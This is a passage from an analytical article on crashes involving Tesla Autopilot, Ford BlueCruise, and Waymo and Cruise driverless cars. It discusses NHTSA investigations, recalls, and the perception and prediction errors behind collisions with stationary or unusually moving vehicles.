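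Ford told the NTSB that higher speeds mean longer ranges, which increase the chance of picking the wrong target. A simple calculation supports this. With cruise control's normal gentle braking, taken here as 3 m/s², and a one-second delay, a car needs about 170 m to stop from 65 mph. At that range, half the width of a lane spans only 0.6 degrees. An error of that size makes the system mistake a car on the shoulder for one in the travel lane, or the other way round.

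### False stops and missed stops

Take a car whose sensors pick up 500 stationary returns an hour from signs, bridges and parked cars, and suppose its software wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of them as an obstacle in the lane. (The numbers are invented.) An error rate of 0.01 percent sounds excellent, but it gives

$$500 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.05$$

false stops an hour, or one every 20 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would get one roughly every three weeks.

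Real obstacles are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose that in 1,000 hours of driving, a stopped vehicle blocks the lane once and the software brakes for it, but the software also brakes falsely 50 times. When it brakes, the chance that the obstacle is real is then 1 in 51, or about 2 percent.

Should a car brake on a 2 percent chance? That depends on what each mistake costs. If $p$ is the probability that the obstacle is real, $C_m$ the harm from missing it and $C_f$ the harm from a false stop, braking does less expected harm when

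$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false stop, the car should brake when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds about 1 percent. But the designer of a driver-assistance system may expect the driver to catch what the software misses. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 missed obstacles, the expected harm of a miss falls to that of a false stop, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. Any probability between the two thresholds would then justify leaving the braking to the driver. The case for a strict filter therefore depends partly on the assumption that drivers are paying attention, and it is much weaker when they stop watching the road.

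Manufacturers tell drivers about some of these limitations. Tesla has warned in its manuals that the cruise control may not brake for stationary vehicles, particularly above 50 mph and when the car in front has just moved out of the way. According to the NTSB, Ford wrote in its manual that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but did not mention that it ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

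While NHTSA was investigating Tesla for braking too little, it was also investigating the company for braking too much, which is real-world evidence for the other side of the trade-off. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records the opening of that inquiry in February 2022, with 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars. Drivers call the problem "phantom braking". In a typical complaint, a car on cruise control or Autopilot suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows across the road.

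When the inquiry ended in June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA or Tesla had received reports about 25,900 of them, approximately. NHTSA noted in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from combined radar and camera to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports to NHTSA fell to 19 in 2025. The agency identified no collisions and closed the case without requiring any action from Tesla.

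No collisions were identified among those 25,900 cars, while the other investigation involved deaths. This is only weak evidence that Tesla should have made its cars quicker to brake. The false stops were mostly moderate slowdowns by the cruise control, which drivers overrode with the accelerator. Full emergency braking at 70 mph would put following traffic in more danger. The cars in the complaints also had some filtering already, and nobody knows how many false stops there would have been with less.

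The link with the switch to cameras shows that the trade-off remains without radar. A camera-only system has no Doppler clutter to discount, but it still has to determine whether a dark patch on the road is a shadow.

### From sixteen crashes to 467

The investigation expanded well beyond crashes with emergency vehicles. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes that were initially alleged to involve Autopilot. Investigators assessed 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, in detail, using sources such as onboard video, event data recorders and logs. They reviewed the other 510, from the following year, in less detail, relying mainly on Tesla's narratives. They excluded about half of the 956, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient.

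The 467 crashes included 211 frontal collisions, 145 crashes in which the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road, and 111 in which the driver had apparently switched off automated steering by accident. The frontal collisions killed 14 people and injured 49. They include the original emergency-vehicle crashes, but NHTSA did not say how many of the 211 involved emergency vehicles, or stationary vehicles in general.

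For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the counts. The distances below assume a steady 70 mph.

| Time hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 313 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 156 to 313 m |
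| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 63 to 156 m |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 63 m |

In 59 of the 109 cases, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, slightly longer than a slow-reacting driver needs to stop from 70 mph. Among 135 incidents with usable data, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 percent either did not steer or steered that late.

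### Why NHTSA blamed driver engagement

NHTSA's case was titled *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* in 2022 and "Autopilot System Driver Controls" when the agency closed it on 25 April 2024. By then, NHTSA had identified a defect concerning driver supervision. It found that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive limits on where and how they could use Autopilot, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

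This choice is reasonable because a Level 2 system by definition relies on the driver to catch what it misses, so a missed obstacle does not by itself break the manufacturer's promise. Weak supervision also accounts for more of the crashes. Bad obstacle detection could explain the 211 frontal collisions but not the other 256 crashes, in which cars slid off wet roads or drifted out of their lanes after the automated steering had switched off.

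NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", since other companies used words like "assist".

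But the visibility figures, the agency's main evidence, don't favour a driver explanation over a perception explanation. With a one-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car at 70 mph can stop in time if its software recognises the hazard about three seconds before impact. Software that recognised each hazard when a driver could first have seen it would therefore also have had time to stop the car in those 59 crashes, and in some of the 42 with shorter visibility. The figures show that the driver and the software both failed to use the time available, and the legal definition of Level 2 made the driver's failure the one to investigate.

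NHTSA acknowledged that the software contributed to severe crashes, which it said happened when a disengaged driver met something Autopilot could not detect or respond to. It asked Tesla and its competitors how their systems detect first-responder scenes but published no comparison of the answers. Its decision to treat driver supervision as the defect is well supported if Tesla's detection was about as good as its competitors', but incomplete if Tesla's was worse.

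NHTSA found that many of the drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". A driver could meet those criteria by resting a hand on the wheel, which did not show that they were looking at the road. This supports the finding that the monitoring was weak, and means that telling drivers to follow the rules would not have been enough.

### The recall and the query that followed

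Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars, every Tesla with Autosteer built for the US market up to that month. According to the filing, Tesla did not concur with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall "in the interest of resolving" the case.

Tesla's remedy was a software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It also added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. None of the changes Tesla listed affected what the car could detect or when it would brake. On controlled-access highways, where the extra checks did not apply, the remedy relied on better alerts and the threat of suspension to prevent a crash with a parked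 fire engine.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether the remedy worked. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Tesla had also told the agency that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that in its own tests with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference in when the driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

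The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than they look. They fell into the same three categories as before, in which NHTSA's lighter review had counted 216 crashes in the year to August 2023. Twenty in about four and a half months is a much lower rate. But the update reached cars gradually and crash reports arrive late, so the drop doesn't show that the remedy worked. A fair test would need the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and NHTSA had already found that gaps in Tesla's data made the crash rate on Autopilot uncertain.

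NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, as having the update. The query still appears to be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began, with no published finding on whether the remedy reduced crashes.

### Ford's BlueCruise crashes

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 offer some evidence that Tesla's lax driver supervision was not the only problem, since they involved Ford, which monitored its drivers more closely. In both crashes, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E was running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera monitors their eyes.

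On 24 February, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, a Ford Mach-E doing 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered in either crash.

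These obstacles were ordinary cars seen from behind, the view that a detector should recognize most easily, so their shape can't have been the difficulty. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, as were some of the Elantra's. But it was dark, and the cars were standing still in a highway lane.

Both Fords were going too fast for the cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle, so only emergency braking was left. The San Antonio car saved no record of what its sensors had detected, possibly because the crash cut the power. The Philadelphia car's record shows that two seconds before impact, its system was tracking a moving car, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The system registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away.

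The camera system had not detected a threat even then, so the NTSB thought the detection most likely came from radar, with confidence too low to trigger braking. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, though nobody knows whether the driver received it. Even full braking at 8 m/s² from 49 feet would have cut the impact speed only from 71 mph to about 62 mph.

The sequence resembles that of the Tesla crashes, with a warning at the last moment, but here Ford gave the NTSB part of the reason. It said it would not expect current systems combining radar and camera to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. It also considered its caution about false detections consistent with the rest of the industry.

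Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, even though the car's cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle above 62 or 65 mph. The manual did not mention this limitation. The NTSB recommended federal guidelines that would base the top speed of such systems on what they can handle. Ford says BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

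The driver monitoring did not ensure that attention. BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In the 30 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver received two warnings while looking at navigation on the central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about a second at most, in brief glances, and the system classified him as attentive. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and apparently holding a phone in front of the windscreen, which the system classified as looking ahead. Monitoring drivers' eyes instead of their hands is therefore not enough if the check is easy to satisfy.

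Crash report counts are not enough to determine whether Tesla or Ford has the bigger problem. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports under NHTSA's order on Level 2 crashes, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford submitted 35. But Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The NTSB concluded that the database of these reports probably does not include all Level 2 crashes.

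There is more direct evidence that the problem extends beyond Tesla. Ford programmed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, and people died in crashes where that rule applied. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) reports four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects. Two of them involved other Ford models with a hands-on system. Many owners also complained that they had to brake hard because the cruise control did not slow for a stopped or slow vehicle.

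NHTSA described the Ford case differently from Tesla's. In January 2025, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 129,222 cars and wrote that the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the crashes. It planned to study both this limitation and drivers' ability to cope with it. The NTSB likewise listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause of the San Antonio crash, after the driver's distraction.

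NHTSA has since taken a similar approach to Tesla in a newer investigation of Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable driver-assistance system. It examined crashes in poor visibility and found that the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it (NHTSA, 2026). The Ford analysis appears to be still open and has not led to a recall. Ford answered another round of questions from NHTSA in August 2025 and later amended some of its answers.

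## Recall filings on a towed pickup and an articulated bus

In most of the Tesla and Ford crashes with stopped vehicles, the cars detected the obstacle too late or with too little confidence to brake. In 2023, driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise, then majority-owned by General Motors, hit a pickup and a city bus, respectively. Both companies reported in recall filings that their software had instead mispredicted how the other vehicle would move. A manufacturer sends these filings to NHTSA when it decides that a product has a safety defect.

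### Two collisions with the same pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a backwards-facing pickup along a centre turn lane. Drivers from both directions use such a lane to turn left and aren't supposed to travel along it. The pickup trailed at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck's driver did not stop. Minutes later, a second Waymo car running the same software hit the same pickup, which was still straddling two lanes.

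In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo described both collisions as contacts between vehicles going the same way at a low relative speed. Nobody was hurt, and neither car had a rider aboard, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

Waymo also had to send the agency a crash report on each collision. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-7013*, a car is heading south at 10:25 a.m. Pacific time, with a listed speed of 35 mph. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-6878*, a car is heading east at 10:27, with a listed speed of 23 mph. The "several minutes" between the collisions in the recall filing were therefore about two, and the tow truck had probably turned left in that time. The second car made the same mistake as the first on a different stretch of road.

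Waymo reported that its cars had mispredicted the pickup's motion, not that they had failed to see it. Only a front corner hit the protruding part of the pickup, and a small steering correction or a little braking would have avoided the contact.

### Pointing one way and moving another

The pickup sat at an odd angle because its front wheels were turned to one side. Waymo wrote that the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle had "a significant steer angle applied". Because the pickup was being towed backwards, that was its front axle, the one that steers. The tow truck had presumably lifted the pickup's back end and left its front wheels rolling on the road.

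A tyre rolls easily in the direction it points and resists sliding sideways, which is why an ordinary trailer falls into line behind whatever pulls it. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the towed body and the tow truck's direction of travel, $L$ the distance from the hitch to the axle on the ground, and $\delta$ the angle between the wheels and the body. If the tyres don't slip and the truck drives straight at speed $v$, then

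$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -\frac{v}{L}\,\frac{\sin(\varphi - \delta)}{\cos\delta}$$

When the wheels are straight, $\delta$ is zero and the angle shrinks towards zero. At 10 m/s, with 4 m between hitch and axle, it shrinks by almost two thirds every 0.4 seconds, so a crooked trailer straightens out within a second or two. If the wheels are turned by 15 degrees, the angle settles just as quickly, but at 15 degrees, because the wheels point along the road only at that angle. The pickup will hold that angle for as long as the truck pulls it straight ahead. At 15 degrees, a full-size pickup behind a truck in the middle of a turn lane would stick out about half a metre into the next lane. Waymo has not said what the angle was in Phoenix.

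The pickup's heading therefore differed from its direction of motion. For an ordinary car in ordinary driving, the two differ by a few degrees at most, and designers have good reasons to rely on heading. A single lidar scan can show heading, whereas measuring the direction of motion requires comparing positions over time. Suppose a vehicle moves 1 m between two scans a tenth of a second apart, and each scan can misplace it by 10 cm to either side. Its measured direction can then be wrong by as much as 11 degrees. Comparing positions a full second apart reduces the error to about 1 degree, but that delay is long in traffic. Heading also gives earlier warning of a manoeuvre, since a car that is pulling out turns before it has moved far sideways.

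Waymo has not published the predictor that its cars used, so the following numbers only illustrate how a mistake of this kind could arise. Take a model that assumes vehicles move where they point. For a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s (close to the speed listed for the eastbound Waymo) with its body at 15 degrees to the road, the model predicts a sideways shift over 3 seconds of

$$v\,t\,\sin\theta = 10 \times 3 \times \sin 15^\circ \approx 7.8 \text{ m}$$

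The true shift is zero. The same model gets the distance along the road nearly right, at 29 m instead of 30.

The direction of the model's error matters a great deal. The pickup's hitched end was ahead and to the left, in the turn lane, and its free end was behind and to the right, in the Waymo's lane. A model that treated the pickup as moving forwards along its own length would forecast it drifting left, out of the Waymo's lane within a quarter of a second and two lanes away by the end of the forecast. A planner using that forecast would have no reason to slow down.

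The software could have made the same error even if it recognised that the pickup was being towed. It might have expected the pickup to swing into line behind the truck, as nearly every towed vehicle does. Waymo's wording fits this possibility at least as well, because the filing describes a towed vehicle that was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle". Under either assumption, the software predicts that the pickup is about to leave the lane. Recomputing the forecast doesn't help, because each new forecast starts with the pickup still in the lane and makes the same prediction.

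A cruder model that simply extrapolated the pickup's motion from the previous second would have correctly predicted that the truck would stay half in the lane. But such a model does worse with cars that are about to turn, which are far more common than pickups towed askew. A developer who tested both models on ordinary traffic would therefore have had good reason to choose the more sophisticated one, which failed here.

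### A recall of software already replaced

Waymo told the Phoenix police and Arizona's Department of Public Safety about the collisions on the day they happened, and NHTSA four days later. Waymo began installing new software on 20 December 2023 and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall followed in February and covered 444 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

Carmakers normally issue a recall to tell owners that their cars need a repair. Waymo owned all 444 cars and had repaired them a month before the recall, so it had no other owners to notify or repairs to make, and its taxi service ran without interruption. The company described the notice as a way to inform the public of an update.

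The filing still has some legal consequences. A letter from NHTSA to Waymo about a later recall sets out the general rules. Once a manufacturer has reported a safety defect, it may not sell the defective product or put it into commerce until it has applied the remedy, and it must send the agency eight quarterly progress reports. These duties have little effect on a company that sells no cars, and the possibility of a recall query, like the one into Tesla's Autopilot update, matters more.

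Waymo called the recall voluntary, and NHTSA did not order it, but the company also wrote in the filing that it was reporting "to fulfill relevant notification obligations". Its own analysis had found the collisions minor and the circumstances exceptionally unlikely to recur. Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates between 15 December and 7 February, and said it had carefully considered the points the agency raised. Its Safety Board decided to file on the last of those dates. Neither side has published NHTSA's points, though the sequence suggests that the agency thought even a rare and harmless failure should be reported.

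### The bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, nine months before the Phoenix collisions, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had front and rear sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus was pulling out from a stop ahead of the car, at an angle that let the car's sensors detect both sections. As the bus straightened into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed down. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward in traffic and predicted that the rear section would follow it, so the car began braking too late.

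It is sensible to use the front of an articulated vehicle to predict where the back will go, and a car that stopped tracking the front section whenever it was hidden would predict turns badly. The problem was that the car gave more weight to an assumption about the hidden front section than to the movement of the rear section, which was visible directly ahead. The joint in such a bus bends but hardly stretches, so if the rear section is slowing, the front section must be slowing too.

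The cost of ignoring the slowdown grows quickly. If a bus brakes at $b$ and the software expects it to hold its speed, then after $t$ seconds the forecast puts the bus too far ahead by

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

With gentle braking at 2 m/s², for example, the error is 1 m after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. By then, a car following 10 m behind would calculate that most of that gap remained when almost none did.

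Cruise installed new software two days after the collision and filed the recall of 300 vehicles on 3 April. It said the fault had caused no other collision and would not recur. In the longer account attached to the form, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise said it was reporting voluntarily "out of an abundance of caution" and to be transparent about an anomalous event.

In both cities, the software used an assumption about how two connected bodies move together that was almost always right. In San Francisco the assumption concerned speed, and the misleading evidence was stored data about a bus section that the car's sensors could no longer detect. The likely error in Phoenix concerned direction, and the pickup was in plain view throughout. The bus is also a marginal case of an unfamiliar configuration, since articulated buses pull out from stops all day in San Francisco. The order of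 events was rare, with both sections visible, then one hidden, then braking within a few seconds.

Cruise traced its fault to a software update released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. Waymo's recall covers software going back to 17 March 2022, so the weakness may have been there for 21 months before a tow truck with a badly secured load exposed it. Testing each new release against scenarios that the previous one handled well might have caught Cruise's error, but it would not have caught Waymo's if the older software had the same weakness.

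Cruise's software kept an assumption about the front of the bus after evidence contradicted it. The Uber software in Tempe made the opposite error by discarding a pedestrian's past positions too readily.

### What the filings leave out

In both filings, the "Description of the Cause" field on NHTSA's form contains only "NR", for "not reported". Waymo entered "NR" or left the field blank in five later filings.

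The omission matters because different causes would call for different repairs. Waymo's description of the defect identifies only a wrong prediction and the circumstances in which it occurred. The cause might have been a shortage of towed vehicles in the training data, a hand-written rule about trailers, or an orientation estimate that the predictor weighted too heavily. Neither company described what it changed, and Waymo's filing calls the fix only a "new software release". If Waymo changed its software to recognise pickups on tow, the repair covers little more than the scene in Phoenix. If it gave measured motion more weight relative to heading, the repair should also help with a car sliding sideways on ice or a trailer with a bent axle.

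Other missing facts include the angle of the pickup, the distance at which the cars detected it, the path they predicted for it, and whether they braked. Nobody has published a timeline of the Phoenix or San Francisco collision like the NTSB's for the Tempe crash, so each account relies on what the company that made the software reported.

Waymo called the Phoenix scenario exceptionally rare but gave no rate. By February 2024 its cars had driven a little over 10 million miles with no one at the wheel, and the company had reported one tow of this kind that led to collisions. (The two collisions count as one event because they involved the same pickup within minutes.) One event in 10 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 2 million miles to one in 400 million. "Rare" is fair across that range, but these figures leave out how often the cars misjudged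 a towed vehicle without hitting it, which would be a better measure of the fault.

Still, the filings are good evidence that prediction was the step that failed. Both companies said so in documents they were legally required to make accurate, and a company has little to gain by inventing a defect in its own product. Cruise also listed the conditions for its fault precisely enough that another developer could build the scene in a simulator and test it.

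### Waymo's later recalls

Waymo has filed at least seven more recalls since.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24E-049 | June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole in an alley |
| 25E-034 | May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| 25E-084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses, then drove on too early |
| 26E-026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop |
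| 26E-035 | Mid-2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones |
| 26E-086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes |
| Manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to an officer directing traffic |

The number of vehicles in each recall mostly reflects how large the fleet was at the time, because every car runs much the same software and shares any fault in it.

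In several of these cases, the cars had again detected the hazard. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a car hit the pole while pulling over at low speed after its perception system gave the pole a "low damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The collision would not have happened unless the map also lacked a hard road edge in front of the pole, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby gave the car a reason to steer away. In the flooding case, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and carried on at reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions with chains and gates to either the way the software detected the barrier or the way it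 responded, but does not say how many of the 16 collisions each explains.

The school-bus recall, like Cruise's, arose from an update that changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that after the August 2025 update, the software sometimes treated cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle. The cars then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025.

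That fix may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into the vehicles in November 2026, and that most of the incidents behind the query came after the date Waymo said it had completed the remedy. The NTSB is separately investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a similar problem on freeways. Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven passed between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. All of Waymo's driverless cars had new software by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. California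 barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo took them off freeways nationwide while it worked on another remedy.

These later events weaken Waymo's assurance about the towed pickup. The company said in each case that it had updated every affected car, but in two cases the same kind of incident happened again within months. None of its later recalls concerns a towed vehicle, which is mildly encouraging. But a scene that occurs once in millions of miles might not recur for a long time, even if the software still can't handle it.

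The recall over manual traffic control involves a mechanism similar to that of the Cruise collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a Waymo car that followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then briefly had its view of the officer blocked, after which a collision occurred. Rivers writes that the fault lay in failing to stay stopped for hand signals. If so, the car stopped following an instruction once it could no longer see the officer, whereas the Cruise car kept predicting forward motion for a bus section it could no longer see. Driving software needs rules for how long to rely on its last observation, and no single time limit suits both an officer's signal, which holds until the officer changes it, and the speed of a bus, which can change in a second.

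None of the seven recalls involves a vehicle in an unfamiliar configuration like the towed pickup. The school buses were ordinary ones making ordinary stops, and the other recalls concern a pole, barriers, water, road closures and a police officer on foot. Events before two of the recalls were more similar. The NHTSA investigation that preceded the recall over chains and gates also covered collisions with parked vehicles, which the recall did not mention. Shortly before the recall over closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were forming a rolling roadblock, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. It had apparently treated the police cars as slow traffic.

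## Video and recovered data on crashes into overturned trucks

Waymo and Cruise named the step at which their software failed. Tesla has published no such account of a crash in Taiwan on 1 June 2020, but a traffic camera filmed it. At 6:35 that morning, a delivery truck rolled over on National Highway 1 near Chiayi. Its driver told police that he had been following a car too closely and swerved when it slowed. He got out unhurt and waited on the road for a salvage vehicle. Nine minutes later, a white Tesla Model 3 passed him and drove through the truck's roof, ending up halfway inside the cargo area.

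### What the camera recorded and what the driver said

Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020) describes footage of the Tesla heading straight for Yeh, who is standing in the inside lane and jumps out of the way when the car doesn't slow down. A puff of smoke then appears as the car brakes, but it loses little speed before it hits the truck. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) reports that the footage also shows another vehicle slowing and driving around the truck. A Taiwanese article, *疑似 Tesla 自動駕駛誤判直撞「插進」翻倒的貨車中*, adds that several earlier cars had changed lanes from a long way off and that most of the later ones stopped in time. Gizmodo Australia's *Tesla Model 3 drives straight into overturned truck* (2020) notes that the crash happened in broad daylight and clear weather.

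So people could see the truck early enough to avoid it, and the Tesla braked too late to make much difference. Even a full second of braking at 8 m/s² would only have cut its speed from 110 km/h to about 81 km/h. The smoke indicates that the tyres were sliding, so the braking was hard, but the video doesn't show whether the driver or automatic emergency braking applied the brakes.

Reports of the car's speed and use of Autopilot come from the Tesla's driver, a 53-year-old man surnamed Huang. He told police that he had set the car to 110 km/h on Autopilot and expected it to slow down or stop for any obstacle, and that he braked when he realised it wouldn't. The car's steady speed and straight course fit his account, but they would also fit an inattentive driver with Autopilot off. Huang had an obvious reason to blame the car, though he also admitted relying on it more than Tesla's instructions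 allow.

The car's logs would show whether Autopilot was on and whether the driver or the software braked. When CleanTechnica's *The Latest “My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot” Kerfuffle* appeared shortly after the crash, nobody had analysed the logs and the police were still investigating. Nobody seems to have published the logs or an official finding since. AI Incident Database's *Tesla on Autopilot Crashed into Flipped Truck on Taiwan Highway* lists only three reports on the crash, all from 2020.

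The sources also disagree about whether a warning sign was in place. Taiwan News reports that one stood 100 m behind the truck, while the Taiwanese article says Yeh had not yet had time to put one out. At 110 km/h, Huang would have reached the truck 3.3 seconds after passing a sign at that distance.

### The guesses made at the time

Tesla owners quoted in the press suggested that the car's sensors couldn't recognize the truck's odd shape, that its white paint hid it, or that reflected sunlight interfered. The sunlight theory is weak because the sun was well to one side of the car. At 6:44 a.m., the sun was about 20 degrees above the horizon in the east-north-east, and the highway runs roughly north to south. A mirror-like reflection from a roof facing the traffic would have gone off to the other side. White paint could have affected only the cameras, and Tesla still fitted its cars with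 radar in 2020.

A car expert cited by China Times said instead that Tesla's automatic braking worked only for moving vehicles and just warned the driver about stationary ones. That is not true in general, because emergency braking slowed the car in about half of the crashes with emergency vehicles that NHTSA examined. A weaker version of this explanation, in which a stationary-object filter delayed the braking, fits the video well.

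The odd-shape theory doesn't explain why the car also failed to slow for Yeh, who was standing upright in daylight, one of the most familiar shapes for a detector. A filter that discounted stationary objects at highway speed could explain both failures. This evidence isn't decisive, because Yeh jumped clear, perhaps before emergency braking would have acted, and a pedestrian on a motorway is also an unfamiliar sight.

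### Fontana, California, May 2021

Eleven months later, another Model 3 hit an overturned truck, this time in the dark. The truck had crashed on the 210 Freeway in Fontana, east of Los Angeles, on 5 May 2021. The Tesla struck it five minutes later, at around 2:40 a.m., according to ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021). The Tesla's driver, Steven Hendrickson, died. The car also hit the truck driver and a motorist who had stopped to help, and both went to hospital with major injuries.

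Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself* (2021) reports that on 13 May, the California Highway Patrol said its preliminary investigation had determined that Autopilot "was engaged". A day later, it said it had made no final determination about the driving mode or whether that mode had contributed to the crash. Hendrickson, the driver, had posted a video of himself in freeway traffic with his hands off the wheel. The video is some evidence of his habits but doesn't establish what he was doing that night.

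NHTSA opened a special crash investigation into the Fontana crash, under the same programme as its Williston investigation. It was the agency's 29th investigation of a crash involving a Tesla, and NBC DFW reported that 25 were still under way. The agency does not appear to have published a report on the Fontana crash.

Darkness offers an explanation for Fontana that is not available for Taiwan. US rules require reflective tape on the sides and rear of large trailers but not on the roof or underside, so a trailer on its side can present a dark surface with no lamps or reflectors. Low-beam headlights light up a dark obstacle only about 60 m ahead. A car at 65 mph that recognised the truck at that distance, with a one-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², would still hit it at about 42 mph. A camera-based system could therefore have recognised the truck as soon as its headlights reached it and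 still have crashed. (Radar doesn't need light, but stationary objects are difficult for it for other reasons.)

### The Wall Street Journal's recovered data

Tesla blacks out almost everything in the reports on driver-assistance crashes that NHTSA has required since 2021, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek has been matching the redacted reports to fatal crashes that local news covered as ordinary accidents. The redactions make it hard to count how often Teslas using driver assistance have hit overturned trucks since 2021.

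In 2024, The Wall Street Journal got around some of this secrecy by obtaining driving computers from salvaged Teslas and having hackers extract the raw Autopilot data, which it paired with footage from the cars' cameras, Notebookcheck reports. The newspaper also matched state accident reports with NHTSA's crash database. It could match 222 crash reports, out of a starting total that ConsumerAffairs' *Investigators think they know why Teslas crash while in Autopilot* puts at about 1,000.

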